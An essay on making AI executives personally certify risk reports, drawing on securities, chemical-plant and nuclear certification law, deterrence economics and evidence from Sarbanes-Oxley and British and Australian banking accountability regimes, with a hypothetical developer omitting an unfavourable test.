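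In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its next two statements. On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based that judgement on its general pace of progress and its expectations of later models, not on anything it had seen in its existing models.

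Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. The November determination doesn't make the August report false, but it does mean that an officer who certified only "no current model has crossed the threshold" could leave out that the company expected to cross it soon. A certificate on this threshold would need separate answers on what the company had observed and what it expected.

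None of this suggests bad faith. Anthropic gave METR the private report that revealed the difference, and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. A statement can also be poorly supported without being false. METR (2026) found that the February report had not adequately supported its conclusion on automated research, and expected a revised public version as the remedy. A correction is more realistic than a penalty for most disputes about ratings.

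### The security chiefs of SolarWinds and Uber

Two cybersecurity cases show how the law treats technical executives accused of hiding problems. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds revealed that hackers had inserted malicious code into one of its products. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Timothy Brown, its security chief, for fraud. The SEC relied partly on a security statement on the company's website that described strong passwords and tight access controls. According to the SEC, Brown and his colleagues had been describing serious weaknesses inside the company.

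In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case. He rejected the claims about general praise for the company's security, which no reasonable investor would rely on, and the claims about its disclosures after the attack, which he thought relied on hindsight. But he allowed the fraud claims over the website statement to continue against both defendants. The statement described passwords and access controls specifically enough for the SEC to compare it with the internal messages.

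The SEC dropped what remained of the case in November 2025. It called this an exercise of its discretion and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone, so the case shows only what a regulator can plausibly allege. It suggests that an AI executive faces more legal risk from a specific claim, such as "our filters screen all traffic", than from a general one, such as "we take biosecurity extremely seriously".

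Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who was Uber's security chief, was convicted, though not for a false certificate. In November 2016, ten days after testifying to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about Uber's data security, he learned that hackers had taken data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Sullivan did not tell the FTC, which was still investigating an earlier breach.

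A jury convicted him in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. Prosecutors proved that he knew about the breach and took steps to hide it, and the false agreements were strong evidence of that. They did not have to show that any estimate was wrong.

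But these crimes would rarely apply to a hidden AI test. The obstruction charge depended on an investigation already under way, and the other charge depended on a felony by the hackers. Northgate's third trial was not a crime, and no agency was investigating it. A certification law would fill that gap by requiring disclosure before any investigation begins.

### Certificates for chemical plants and nuclear reactors

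The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to file a risk management plan. For most plants, the person who signs the plan certifies that it is true, accurate and complete to the best of her "knowledge, information, and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". This wording protects a signer who made a reasonable inquiry and an honest mistake, but not one who made no inquiry, because her signature claims that she did. Under the Clean Air Act, a person who knowingly makes a false material statement in a required document, or knowingly omits material information from one, can be imprisoned for up to two years.

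The EPA also avoids unprovable probabilities by requiring a plant to calculate how far a worst-case release would spread, rather than estimate how likely a disaster is. The EPA fixes the assumptions for this calculation. For a toxic gas, the plant must usually assume that its largest vessel empties in ten minutes in nearly still air. The plant must also list its serious accidents over the past five years. An inspector can repeat the calculation and check the list.

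An AI regulator could prescribe scenarios in the same way, for example by requiring every developer to report how much a model helps novices with a standard set of tasks. But this approach covers only the dangers on the list. In April 2013 a fertilizer warehouse in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The company had filed a plan with the EPA for its ammonia, but the explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which the programme did not cover.

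Nuclear operators have a stricter duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the information they provide to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". An operator can break this rule by honest mistake, although the NRC considers intent when it chooses a penalty. An operator that finds information with significant implications for public safety must also tell the NRC within two working days, even if no report is due. A separate rule allows the NRC to act against individuals who deliberately submit information they know to be incomplete or inaccurate.

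A case at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio tested these rules. In autumn 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in reactors of this type, and the operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep the reactor running past the end of the year. FirstEnergy's staff assured the NRC that earlier inspections of the reactor's lid had been thorough, although deposits of boric acid had prevented inspectors from seeing parts of it. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

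The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, and the company paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors could compare what its employees had written about the inspections with videos of the lid, so they did not have to prove how likely an accident had been. Juries convicted two employees, Andrew Siemaszko and David Geisen, of concealment and false statements. Neither was a senior executive, and both received probation.

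Geisen's case also shows that the outcome can depend on the mental state a rule requires. The NRC had banned him from the industry for five years, but its licensing board overturned the ban in 2009 because the agency had not proved that he knew the statements were false. His criminal conviction did not settle the point, because the judge had allowed the jury to convict if he had deliberately avoided the truth, while the NRC's rule on individuals required actual knowledge. A law on AI certificates should expressly treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

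### Model wording for an AI risk report

A certificate for AI could combine the chemical industry's "reasonable inquiry" with the nuclear industry's duty of completeness. It would cover mainly facts about the company's evidence, since a court can check those. One possible version is:

1. **Tests.** Annex A lists every test that the company planned in order to assess a danger covered by this report and began during the reporting period. It includes tests that the company stopped, excluded or repeated, with the results and the reason for each exclusion.
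2. **Safeguards.** Each safeguard operated throughout the period on all the uses this report describes, except for the failures in Annex B.
3. **Estimates.** Next to each risk estimate, this report gives the highest and lowest estimates by anyone responsible for assessing that risk, whether written or spoken, and explains why the company chose its own. It separates what the company has observed from what it expects.
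4. **Belief.** I believe the company's estimates. I know of no other fact that would lead a reasonable reader to think the risk materially higher.
5. **Inquiry.** I have read this report and its annexes. I have asked the head of each testing and safeguards team for a signed account of any disagreement, and I attach the replies.
6. **Accuracy.** To the best of my knowledge, information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry, this report is true, complete and not misleading. I will correct any material error within five working days of learning of it.

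If Northgate's chief executive knew of the 1-in-200 estimate and left it out, the third statement would be false. The team's spreadsheet and one email sending it to her would prove most of the case, and no expert would have to testify about the true risk of a catastrophe.

If the executive had never asked for the team's estimate, she could not claim ignorance, because the fifth statement would be a lie about her inquiry. If she asked and the head of testing hid the estimate, she would probably avoid punishment. The law would need a penalty for him, which the British model of responsibility could provide.

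She could also publish both figures and explain why she preferred 1 in 10,000. If she believed her explanation, the certificate would be true, even if a catastrophe followed. Readers would at least know that the company's experts thought the risk was 50 times higher, and a regulator could ask about the difference before the release.

The first statement would also have required the report to include Northgate's third trial. The testing team could still have excluded the result because two participants had laboratory training, but it would have had to publish the result and its reason for excluding it. In Anthropic's case, the third statement would have required the company to disclose the uncertainty about the factor of 2 next to the public estimate. The company might object that some of the evidence would help its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already has a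 section on publishing and redacting risk reports. A law could also allow redactions in the public version as long as the officer certified the full version to a regulator.

The wording has two weaknesses. A company could avoid having any estimates to disclose by telling its staff never to put a number on a risk. The regulator could respond by requiring a numerical range for each danger, though some of those numbers would be little better than guesses. The company could also list so many tests that nobody noticed the one with a bad result. Annex A should therefore begin with the results that point to the greatest danger, and the chief executive should have to initial that page.

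## Why a personal penalty might deter understatement, and when it cannot

Even a certificate that a court can prove false will change an executive's behaviour only if she fears the punishment more than she wants what she gains by signing. The case for personal penalties has five premises:

1. A developer that could not pay for a disaster ignores the part it could not pay for.
2. The developer will not discipline its own officers enough to make them report risks honestly.
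3. An officer weighs what she gains from understating a risk against the punishment she expects.
4. The law can threaten her with something that outweighs the gain.
5. Investigators catch and punish enough liars for her to take the threat seriously.

Economic theory supports the first four fairly well. Whether investigators would catch enough liars is much less certain.

### Disasters that cost more than the company owns

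A person or company is judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full damages they owe. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident. That person will treat it like a $30,000 accident because that is all they can lose, so they may take on risks they should avoid and spend too little on preventing accidents.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies this to AI and, for scale, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose Northgate is worth $500 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would reduce the chance of a disaster on that scale by 1 in 1,000. On average, the safeguard would save the public $16 billion but save Northgate only $500 million, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Northgate therefore has no financial reason to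 buy the safeguard, and it has a reason to prefer a risk report in which the safeguard looks unnecessary.

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company could not, to give them a reason to watch each other. That would give the industry more reason to avoid a disaster, but an officer would still have her own reasons to understate a risk.

### When to punish the officer as well as the company

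Even if a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, fining the company alone may not deter its employees enough. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) explains why. The company can fire an employee or sue her, but she may find another job and may have little money to pay damages.

In their example, an employee can reduce the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, which costs her the equivalent of $2,000. This is worthwhile because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm. But if the worst the company can do is withhold her pay of about $32,000, she is better off being careless. If the state adds a $100,000 fine after an accident, she takes care. The company has to pay her about $1,000 more for accepting the risk of a fine, but its expected cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000.

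The employee in this example is less careful than her company wants, but Northgate's chief executive may be doing exactly what the company wants when she understates a risk. The company could even compensate her for the chance of being punished. If she faced a 10% chance of a punishment that she would pay $205 million to avoid, about $20.5 million in extra shares would cover it, which is cheap if an early release is worth $1 billion to Northgate. A written agreement to do this would be excellent evidence against both of them, but without one, the extra shares would look much like any other generous pay package. The possibility of prison makes such a deal harder to reach, because some people would not risk prison for any sum.

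*The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) sets out the conditions under which it makes no difference whether the state fines the company or the employee. The company must be able to see what the employee does and adjust her pay to match, and her pay must also reflect the risks the company takes. The state must set the right fine, and both must be able to pay it. Several of these conditions fail for AI risk reports. The harm may appear years after the officer has left, and neither she nor the company could pay for it. Where pay reflects neither the employee's conduct nor the company's, Segerson and Tietenberg conclude that the state should penalise both.

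Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, describes managers' personal liability as a backstop for companies with too little money, and also as part of a "gatekeeper strategy", in which the law penalises people who could have prevented misconduct by refusing to help. A certifying officer would be a gatekeeper if Northgate could not release a model without her signature. But this works only if the company cannot easily find someone more willing to sign, which is a good reason to require the signature of the chief executive rather than of an officer the chief executive can replace.

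Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the company's liability by the amount of the employee's fine, so that the fine and the remaining liability together equal the harm. This reduction is unnecessary when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe, because the developer would pay only a small part of the harm anyway.

### What an officer stands to gain and lose

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if she expects to be better off than she would be by using her time and money in another way. In the simplest version, a threat deters an officer if

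chance of punishment × cost of the penalty to her > her gain from understating.

Suppose an honest rating would delay Northgate's release and reduce the value of the chief executive's shares by $20 million. A fine of $5 million, the maximum under section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley, could not deter her even if she were certain to pay it, because she would still be $15 million better off.

Becker measures the cost of a prison sentence as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value she places on her lost freedom, so the same sentence usually costs a high earner more. If two years in prison would cost the chief executive $120 million in earnings, and she would pay another $80 million to avoid being locked up, the sentence and the fine together cost her $205 million. The threat then deters her if the chance of punishment is above 20 ÷ 205, or about 10%.

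This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Gain from understating | Cost of the penalty to her | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $20 million | $5 million | No chance is high enough |
| Fine, and she must give up the gain | $20 million | $25 million | 80% |
| Prison and fine | $20 million | $205 million | 10% |
| Prison and fine, and she must give up the gain | $20 million | $225 million | 9% |
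| She minds prison half as much | $20 million | $105 million | 19% |
| Her shares are worth three times as much | $60 million | $205 million | 29% |
| Punishment comes after five years, and she discounts it by 10% a year | $20 million | $127 million | 16% |

A 10% chance of conviction requires several things to go right. If investigators had a 40% chance of finding the omission, prosecutors then had a 40% chance of bringing charges, and a jury had a 60% chance of convicting, the overall chance would be 9.6%, just under the 10% needed. It could easily be lower, because it is hard to prove what an officer believed. The few prosecutions under Sarbanes-Oxley don't show what the actual chance is, because nobody knows how many executives signed false certificates and got away with it.

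A legislature could compensate with longer sentences, which look cheaper than hiring investigators. For an officer who is neutral about risk, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. But Becker shows that people who like taking risks respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. Founders who have bet their careers on AI may well be such people, in which case a regulator with good investigators would deter them better than a 20-year maximum sentence.

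The gain may also be mostly non-financial. Friedman argues that the first company to release a highly advanced model could win a large share of the market and even geopolitical influence. An officer who thinks the world will be safer if her company wins might value an early release at $250 million. A penalty that costs her $205 million would not deter her even if it were certain.

### Why prison escapes the limit of wealth

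Individuals are usually much poorer than the companies they run, so moving a fine from the company to an officer worsens the problem of unpayable penalties. Polinsky and Shavell thought in 1993 that even the top officers of most companies were unlikely to be worth several million dollars. Some AI founders are now worth billions, but that is a tiny fraction of $16 trillion.

The state can collect somewhat more than a company could, because a person who faces jail for not paying will borrow from friends and relatives. Beyond what the officer can pay or borrow, only prison, a ban or a ruined reputation can add to the threat, because even a bankrupt officer still has freedom, future work and standing to lose. Prison is the most reliable of these, since a ban means little to someone about to retire.

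*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates people who escape being caught from people who cannot pay, two groups that earlier writers often treated as one. If investigators catch one liar in ten, a fine ten times as large can make up for the nine who escape, but only if the liar who is caught can pay it.

The penalty for a false certificate only has to outweigh the gain from lying, not match the harm from a catastrophe. Segerson and Tietenberg reach a similar result for prison sentences that depend on careless conduct. The sentence needed is the offender's benefit from the conduct divided by the chance of punishment, and it can be shorter if prison also damages the offender's reputation. With a gain of $20 million and a 10% chance of punishment, the chief executive must face a total loss equivalent to $200 million. If the disgrace would be half as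 bad for her as the sentence itself, a sentence she considers as bad as losing about $133 million is enough.

A very large fine could therefore deter a very rich officer, if the legislature allowed such a fine. It would work less well on a head of testing who had $2 million in savings and stood to gain $3 million from understating the risk. Even a fine that took all $5 million would deter her only if the chance of paying it was above 60%.

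A fine transfers money to the state, while a prison sentence uses public money and the prisoner's working time. Both pairs of economists therefore prefer to imprison people only for falling below a standard of conduct, rather than whenever harm occurs. If the threat works, nearly everyone meets the standard and few people go to prison. Segerson and Tietenberg point to the US Clean Water Act, which at the time allowed up to a year in prison for a first negligent violation.

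### Punishing the signature or waiting for the disaster

Suppose Northgate's risk team is right that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 200 a year. A penalty imposed only after a catastrophe has about a 2.5% chance of applying in the next five years, even if conviction is then certain. If the chief executive considers the penalty as bad as losing $205 million, its expected cost to her is about $5 million, a quarter of her gain. The penalty would have to be as bad as losing more than $800 million to deter her.

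Even that calculation assumes that the courts still work and the evidence survives. A severe enough disaster could kill the officer, destroy the company's records or leave the government with more urgent things to do.

A penalty for signing an incomplete report can apply as soon as an inspector finds the missing trial. If inspectors examined half of all reports and found half of the serious omissions in them, and prosecutors won convictions in half of those cases, the chance of punishment would be 12.5%. The expected cost to the executive would be about $26 million, enough to deter her.

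### Officers who expect AI to change everything

Some people who run AI companies expect their technology to transform or ruin the world within a few years, and they might not care much about a trial after that. The case against Jes Staley took almost six years from Barclays' letter to the final penalty.

Fear of extinction alone would not remove the deterrent. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the risk at between 10% and 25%. If Northgate's chief executive thought there was a 25% chance that nobody would be alive to punish her, the chance of punishment in the remaining cases would have to be 13% instead of 10% to deter her. But if she thought there was only a one-in-three chance that courts would still matter to her by then, the chance of punishment in those cases would have to be 29%.

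The same beliefs should also make her care less about shares she cannot sell for several years. They would not make her care less about winning the race, so the objection is most serious for officers who want power or believe they are saving the world. The best reply is for the regulator to act quickly. If it could suspend an officer or hold back a release within weeks, the deterrent would not depend on what she thought the world would look like in 2035. Holding back the release would also deny her what she lied to get.

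### Overstated risks, missing tests and missing records

Courts make mistakes, so an honest officer also has reason to fear the penalty. If she faced a 3% chance of a wrongful conviction that would cost her $205 million, signing would have an expected cost of about $6 million. She might rate a "very low" risk as "moderate" to protect herself. If every developer did this, regulators would find it harder to tell which models were dangerous.

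Wrongly convicting honest officers also weakens the threat to liars. If liars face a 12% chance of conviction and honest officers face 3%, lying raises the risk by only nine percentage points. That added risk is equivalent to a cost of about $18.5 million, less than the $20 million gain from lying.

A company has reason not to overstate risk too far, because a higher rating may force it to add safeguards or delay its release. A legislature can also forbid misleading statements in either direction and require proof that the officer knew her statement was false. But if the law punished only officers who knew their statements were false, Northgate might never have started its third trial.

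Kraakman discusses this problem for companies. A company that looks for misconduct can prevent some of it, but it also produces evidence against itself, so it may decide not to look. Hamdani and Klement similarly find that very harsh penalties on professional firms can discourage them from monitoring their own people. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) considers rules that remove this disadvantage of monitoring, such as lower penalties for companies that monitor properly and report what they find. For AI, the law could also set a minimum list of tests, so that leaving one out would itself be a violation.

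Written records are harder to protect. If staff at Northgate discussed bad results only in person, the chance of convicting the chief executive might fall from 12.5% to 6%, and the penalty would no longer deter her. The company may help hide the evidence against her if it also incriminates the company. A legal duty to keep test logs would help, because an inspector can easily show that a log is missing, but it would not stop a scientist from raising doubts with the chief executive only in person.

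### Who takes the job and who takes the blame

A cautious person might refuse to be the certifying officer, and the company might then appoint someone overconfident or indifferent to the risk. Polinsky and Shavell expect employees to demand higher pay if they face personal penalties. An honest officer with a 3% chance of wrongful conviction would want about $6 million more, which a frontier developer could afford. But money would not attract someone who would not accept any risk of prison, and that may be the kind of person who should be checking the report.

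How serious this is depends on the mental state the law requires. Kraakman notes that managers can avoid liability for deliberate fraud by not making misleading statements. A negligence rule can also penalize honest officers, so it would make sense to reserve prison for knowing falsehoods and use fines or bans for carelessness.

The company might also blame a junior employee. Polinsky and Shavell point out that it can be hard to establish which member of a team caused a harm. A certificate names the responsible officer in advance, but she can still claim that a subordinate deceived her. Lower penalties for companies that cooperate could encourage them to shift blame this way. Northgate would have a good reason to hand over the messages of the tester who excluded the third trial and keep quiet about the executive who wanted a reassuring result. A regulator should therefore give the company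 credit only if it also discloses what its senior officers knew.

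## What studies of certification and accountability rules have found

No law has yet made an AI executive certify a risk report, so nobody can measure whether certification makes the reports more honest. The available evidence comes from corporate financial reporting, banking, and experiments in which ordinary people took an oath before a task that rewarded lying.

### How investors reacted to the sworn statements of 2002

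In June 2002 the SEC ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to swear that their companies' accounts were accurate. If investors thought an oath made accounts more believable, share prices should have risen when executives took it and fallen when they refused. To test this, researchers estimate how each company's shares usually move with the market and treat the rest of the day's movement, called the abnormal return, as a response to the news.

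*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) studied the 688 companies with a certification deadline of 14 August and found no market reaction to the certificates or to the companies that missed the deadline. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Florida State University (2007), where he taught. More than 95% of the companies certified on time, and the rest were bankrupt or had well-known accounting problems. CNN Money (2002) listed WorldCom, whose accounts investors already distrusted, among those that had not signed.

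Other researchers found gains. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 40 companies that own banks and estimated that their stocks gained a total of 0.85% to 1%. Most of the stocks did not rise noticeably on the day their company certified. But the first two companies to certify, North Fork and Hibernia, gained more than 2% when they did so on 31 July, and those that had not yet certified gained 0.45% to 0.75% that day. Hirtle thinks investors took the first two certifications as a sign that the other companies would certify too, so she added the gain on 31 July to the gain on each company's own date.

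Her result therefore depends heavily on one day of trading, 31 July, the day after President Bush signed Sarbanes-Oxley. Her best check is a comparison with the 25 next-largest banks, which the SEC's order did not cover. They gained nothing that day, although the Act applied to them too.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, looked beyond banks and found an average gain at companies that certified by the deadline. The gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell their shares also narrowed, which usually means traders are less worried that others know more than they do. Bai, Hu and Hsiao (2022), in *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation*, also found gains.

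The findings may conflict partly because investors already knew more about some companies than others. Hirtle found that gains tended to be larger at banks with more features that make their loans and trading positions hard for outsiders to value. Chang and colleagues found larger gains at companies that were under investigation, recorded revenue aggressively, or used Arthur Andersen, Enron's disgraced auditor. A gain at the few companies investors doubted might not show up in an average over hundreds.

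That cannot be the whole explanation, because Chang and colleagues found an average gain among largely the same companies for which Bhattacharya and his co-authors found none. The timing of the certificates is a problem for both studies. A week before the deadline, executives at only 87 of 704 companies had certified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results*, so most of the certificates arrived within a few days of each other. US shares also rallied on deadline day. When hundreds of companies certify on the same few dates, other news from those dates can look like an effect of certification, and a small change in how researchers adjust for the market can create or remove a gain of less than 1%.

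The oaths probably told investors little, except about companies they already distrusted. Even a clear gain would show only that investors trusted the accounts more, not that the accounts had become more accurate.

*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) reports that companies whose executives certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their profits. But honest executives have less to fear from signing, so these companies may already have been more honest before they certified. If one AI developer certified voluntarily and its rivals did not, readers might learn something about the rivals, but not what effect compulsory certification would have.

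Theory also gives a reason to be wary of a law that requires only disclosure, as California's SB 53 does. *The Value of Mandatory Certification* (Jiang, Xin and Xiong, 2023) models a manager who picks projects to raise the short-term share price. She always picks the best project if the law requires both disclosure and certification. If it requires only disclosure, she can make worse choices than if it required neither. The model is not based on data, so it cannot show how much a signature changes a real manager's honesty.

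### Whether managers reported more honestly

The largest study of behaviour is *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007). It covers 8,157 companies outside finance from 1987 to 2005 and examines two ways of making a company's profits look better.

One is to manipulate the accounts. Profit differs from cash because accountants record some income before the money arrives and spread some costs over later years. These adjustments, known as accruals, require judgement, so managers can abuse them. The researchers estimated the normal level of accruals for each industry and year, and treated unusually large departures as a sign of manipulation.

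A company can also improve its reported figures by changing the business itself. It can cut research or advertising, offer discounts to bring sales forward, or make more goods than it needs so that each one appears to cost less. The accounts are then accurate, but the company did those things only to improve the figures. In a survey of executives that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target.

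Manipulation of accounts rose until 2001, peaking during the scandals, and fell after Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley. Manipulation of business operations then rose. Companies that had barely met a target, such as the previous year's profit, made the same switch. Cohen and colleagues suggest that managers moved to methods that cost shareholders more but are harder to detect.

They also concede that the cause of the decline "cannot be inferred from this analysis". Besides requiring certificates, the Act created a new regulator for auditors, stopped them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, strengthened audit committees and lengthened prison sentences. Arthur Andersen collapsed in the same year, and executives saw their peers arrested on television. Certification also began at almost the same time for every listed company, so there was no similar group of uncertified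 American companies for comparison. Accruals reverse over time, so some fall after the peak of 2000 and 2001 was likely anyway.

Later work has weakened the result somewhat. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the analysis "with mixed success". Their results supported many of the original conclusions, but the two trends depended on some of the methods chosen, and the evidence that managers swapped one kind of manipulation for the other was weaker after 2002.

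India offers a closer comparison, because its Companies Act of 2013 required executives to certify annual accounts but not quarterly ones. A manager who rounds a profit of 198 million rupees up to 201 million changes the second digit from nine to zero, so widespread rounding leaves too many zeros and too few nines in that position. Annual profits showed this pattern before the Act, but it was no longer detectable afterwards, while the pattern in quarterly profits did not diminish. This difference within the same companies is consistent with certification reducing the rounding. But the Act also changed the rules for auditors, who check annual accounts more thoroughly than quarterly ones.

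For AI, the switch that Cohen and colleagues describe may matter more than the decline. The easiest way for Northgate's staff to avoid certifying a bad trial is not to run it. They could also recruit too few novices for the trial to have much chance of detecting an effect, or test the model before its final round of training, and every sentence in the report would still be true. A developer might instead make the report look better by making the model safer, which is the purpose of the law, but that usually costs more than a weaker test.

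### What happens to managers who get caught

A certificate can deter lying only if getting caught harms the signer. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department held responsible in 788 cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of enforcement, 93% had lost their jobs, most of them by being fired. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges and penalties, including jail sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

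These figures cover people whom the authorities had already chosen to pursue, and most of the period was before certification. They show that being caught was often ruinous, but they don't measure how likely it was.

*Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) compares what executives gained from misconduct with what they lost. It covers 237 serious cases from 2003 to 2015: 37 from SEC enforcement, 100 from shareholder lawsuits and 100 from restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. Companies fired only 39% of the executives when the misconduct was discovered. The average executive gained $10 million and lost $26.7 million, but 25.9% gained more than they lost.

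The result differs from the earlier figure of 93% partly because the studies selected different cases. In the SEC cases, only 2.7% of executives made a net gain, compared with 32.1% in the restatements, where nobody had necessarily proved or even alleged fraud. Amiram and colleagues also excluded people under criminal investigation from their SEC cases, because they could not estimate the monetary cost of prison, and they did not count the harm from disgrace, so their figures understate what the worst offenders lose.

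They then asked how many of these executives would have found misconduct worthwhile if they had known their own gains and losses in advance. With a 25% chance of detection, more than half would have, and with a 5% chance, 78% would have. As in the earlier example of Northgate's chief executive, whether misconduct was worthwhile depended largely on the chance of detection.

Most of the losses came from sources other than legal penalties. The finance chief of OCZ Technology, whom the SEC charged with accounting fraud, lost about $7.1 million when the company's shares fell and about $400,000 in future pay. His fines and repayments came to $130,000, less than 2% of the total. Shareholders punish false accounts because they have lost money. They may not punish a developer for leaving a bioweapons trial out of a risk report if the omission has no effect on profits, and deterrence would then depend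 almost entirely on the legal penalty.

### Finance chiefs' careers and corporate caution

Certification seems to have changed the careers of the finance chiefs who sign. *Increased Disclosure Requirements and Corporate Governance Decisions* (Wang, 2010) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, finance chiefs at companies with weak internal controls earned less and lost their jobs more often. Those at companies with strong controls earned more and were no more likely than before to be forced out. This is encouraging because boards appear to have rewarded the part of the job that the certificate covers. But the Act also made companies disclose weak controls, and boards may have been responding more to the embarrassment of disclosure than to the certification.

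*The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022) compared what happened to chief executives at companies just above and below a size limit in the Act. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth at least $75 million had to have outsiders review their internal controls, while smaller ones were exempt. The study had complete records for 752 restatements at 410 companies and used the first restatement at each.

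After the Act, the exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace the chief executive following a restatement, while the companies under the full rules became 26% less likely. There was no such effect for finance chiefs, who are more directly connected to the accounts. The researchers think that complying with a strict law makes a company look respectable, so its board feels less pressure to replace the chief executive.

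Chief executives in both groups had to certify, so the signature itself cannot explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that a chief executive whose controls have passed an outside review can more easily blame somebody else. Either way, rules for AI could have a similar effect. If Northgate's chief executive had completed every step of an official procedure, her board might be more forgiving when it learned of the missing trial.

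The Act may also have made companies more cautious. *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) found that American companies took fewer risks after 2002 than British and Canadian companies, based on measures such as investment, research spending and cash reserves. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014) found that overconfident chief executives cut investment and risk after the Act, and that their companies then performed better. The paper attributes this to closer oversight and more varied advice, which came from parts of the Act other than certification, such as its rules on boards.

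Whether such caution would be beneficial at an AI developer depends on what the company cuts. Delaying a dangerous model would reduce risk, but accountants also record safety research as research spending, so the company could cut that too.

### What British and Australian banks reported

The evidence on the British regime consists mainly of managers' own opinions. For the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the regulator surveyed 140 banks and insurers, and about 120 responded. It reported that 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had changed behaviour for the better.

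Banks have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work. The PRA acknowledged this and urged "a degree of caution". Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. The small sample matters less than possible bias, since 120 candid answers from a balanced sample would be quite informative. A similar review, the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, used interviews with 45 people at 15 firms and did not check their accounts against documents.

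The best independent sign of change is an annual survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. The share who agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the survey covered more firms by 2019, and it had no comparison group outside the regime.

Firms' disciplinary reports are less favorable to the regime. A firm must notify the regulator if it disciplines a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices, which it called a modest number, from an industry with roughly 7,850 senior posts. The PRA also reported that firms had cut pay after nearly 400 risk events between 2014 and 2018, but it could not show that the regime had added anything to existing pay rules.

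Regulators have brought few cases. From January 2016 to the 2020 evaluation, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and the cases it brought mostly concerned conduct under the previous rules. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reports 34 FCA investigations up to September 2020, of which 11 had ended without action and one had led to a fine. Lawyers told Reuters journalist Huw Jones that they were surprised at how few penalties there had been.

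The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened 12 cases against senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and only one in the first ten months of 2024, when it also closed 16, according to figures obtained by the law firm HSF Kramer (2024). The law firm Linklaters (2026) reports that 56% of the enforcement cases of all kinds that the FCA closed in 2025/26 ended in action (20 of 36), up from 42% the year before (34 of 81). The regulator now seems to choose its cases more carefully.

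As with Sarbanes-Oxley prosecutions, a low count of cases could mean either that managers fear the rules or that regulators are missing misconduct.

Australia introduced a similar regime for banks in 2018. For *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) surveyed and interviewed 41 people at 15 organisations and concluded that executives felt more accountable and managed risk more diligently. Sheedy also reported early results in which people under the regime felt the most accountable but did not suffer excessive stress. This somewhat eases the concern that personal liability would drive good managers away.

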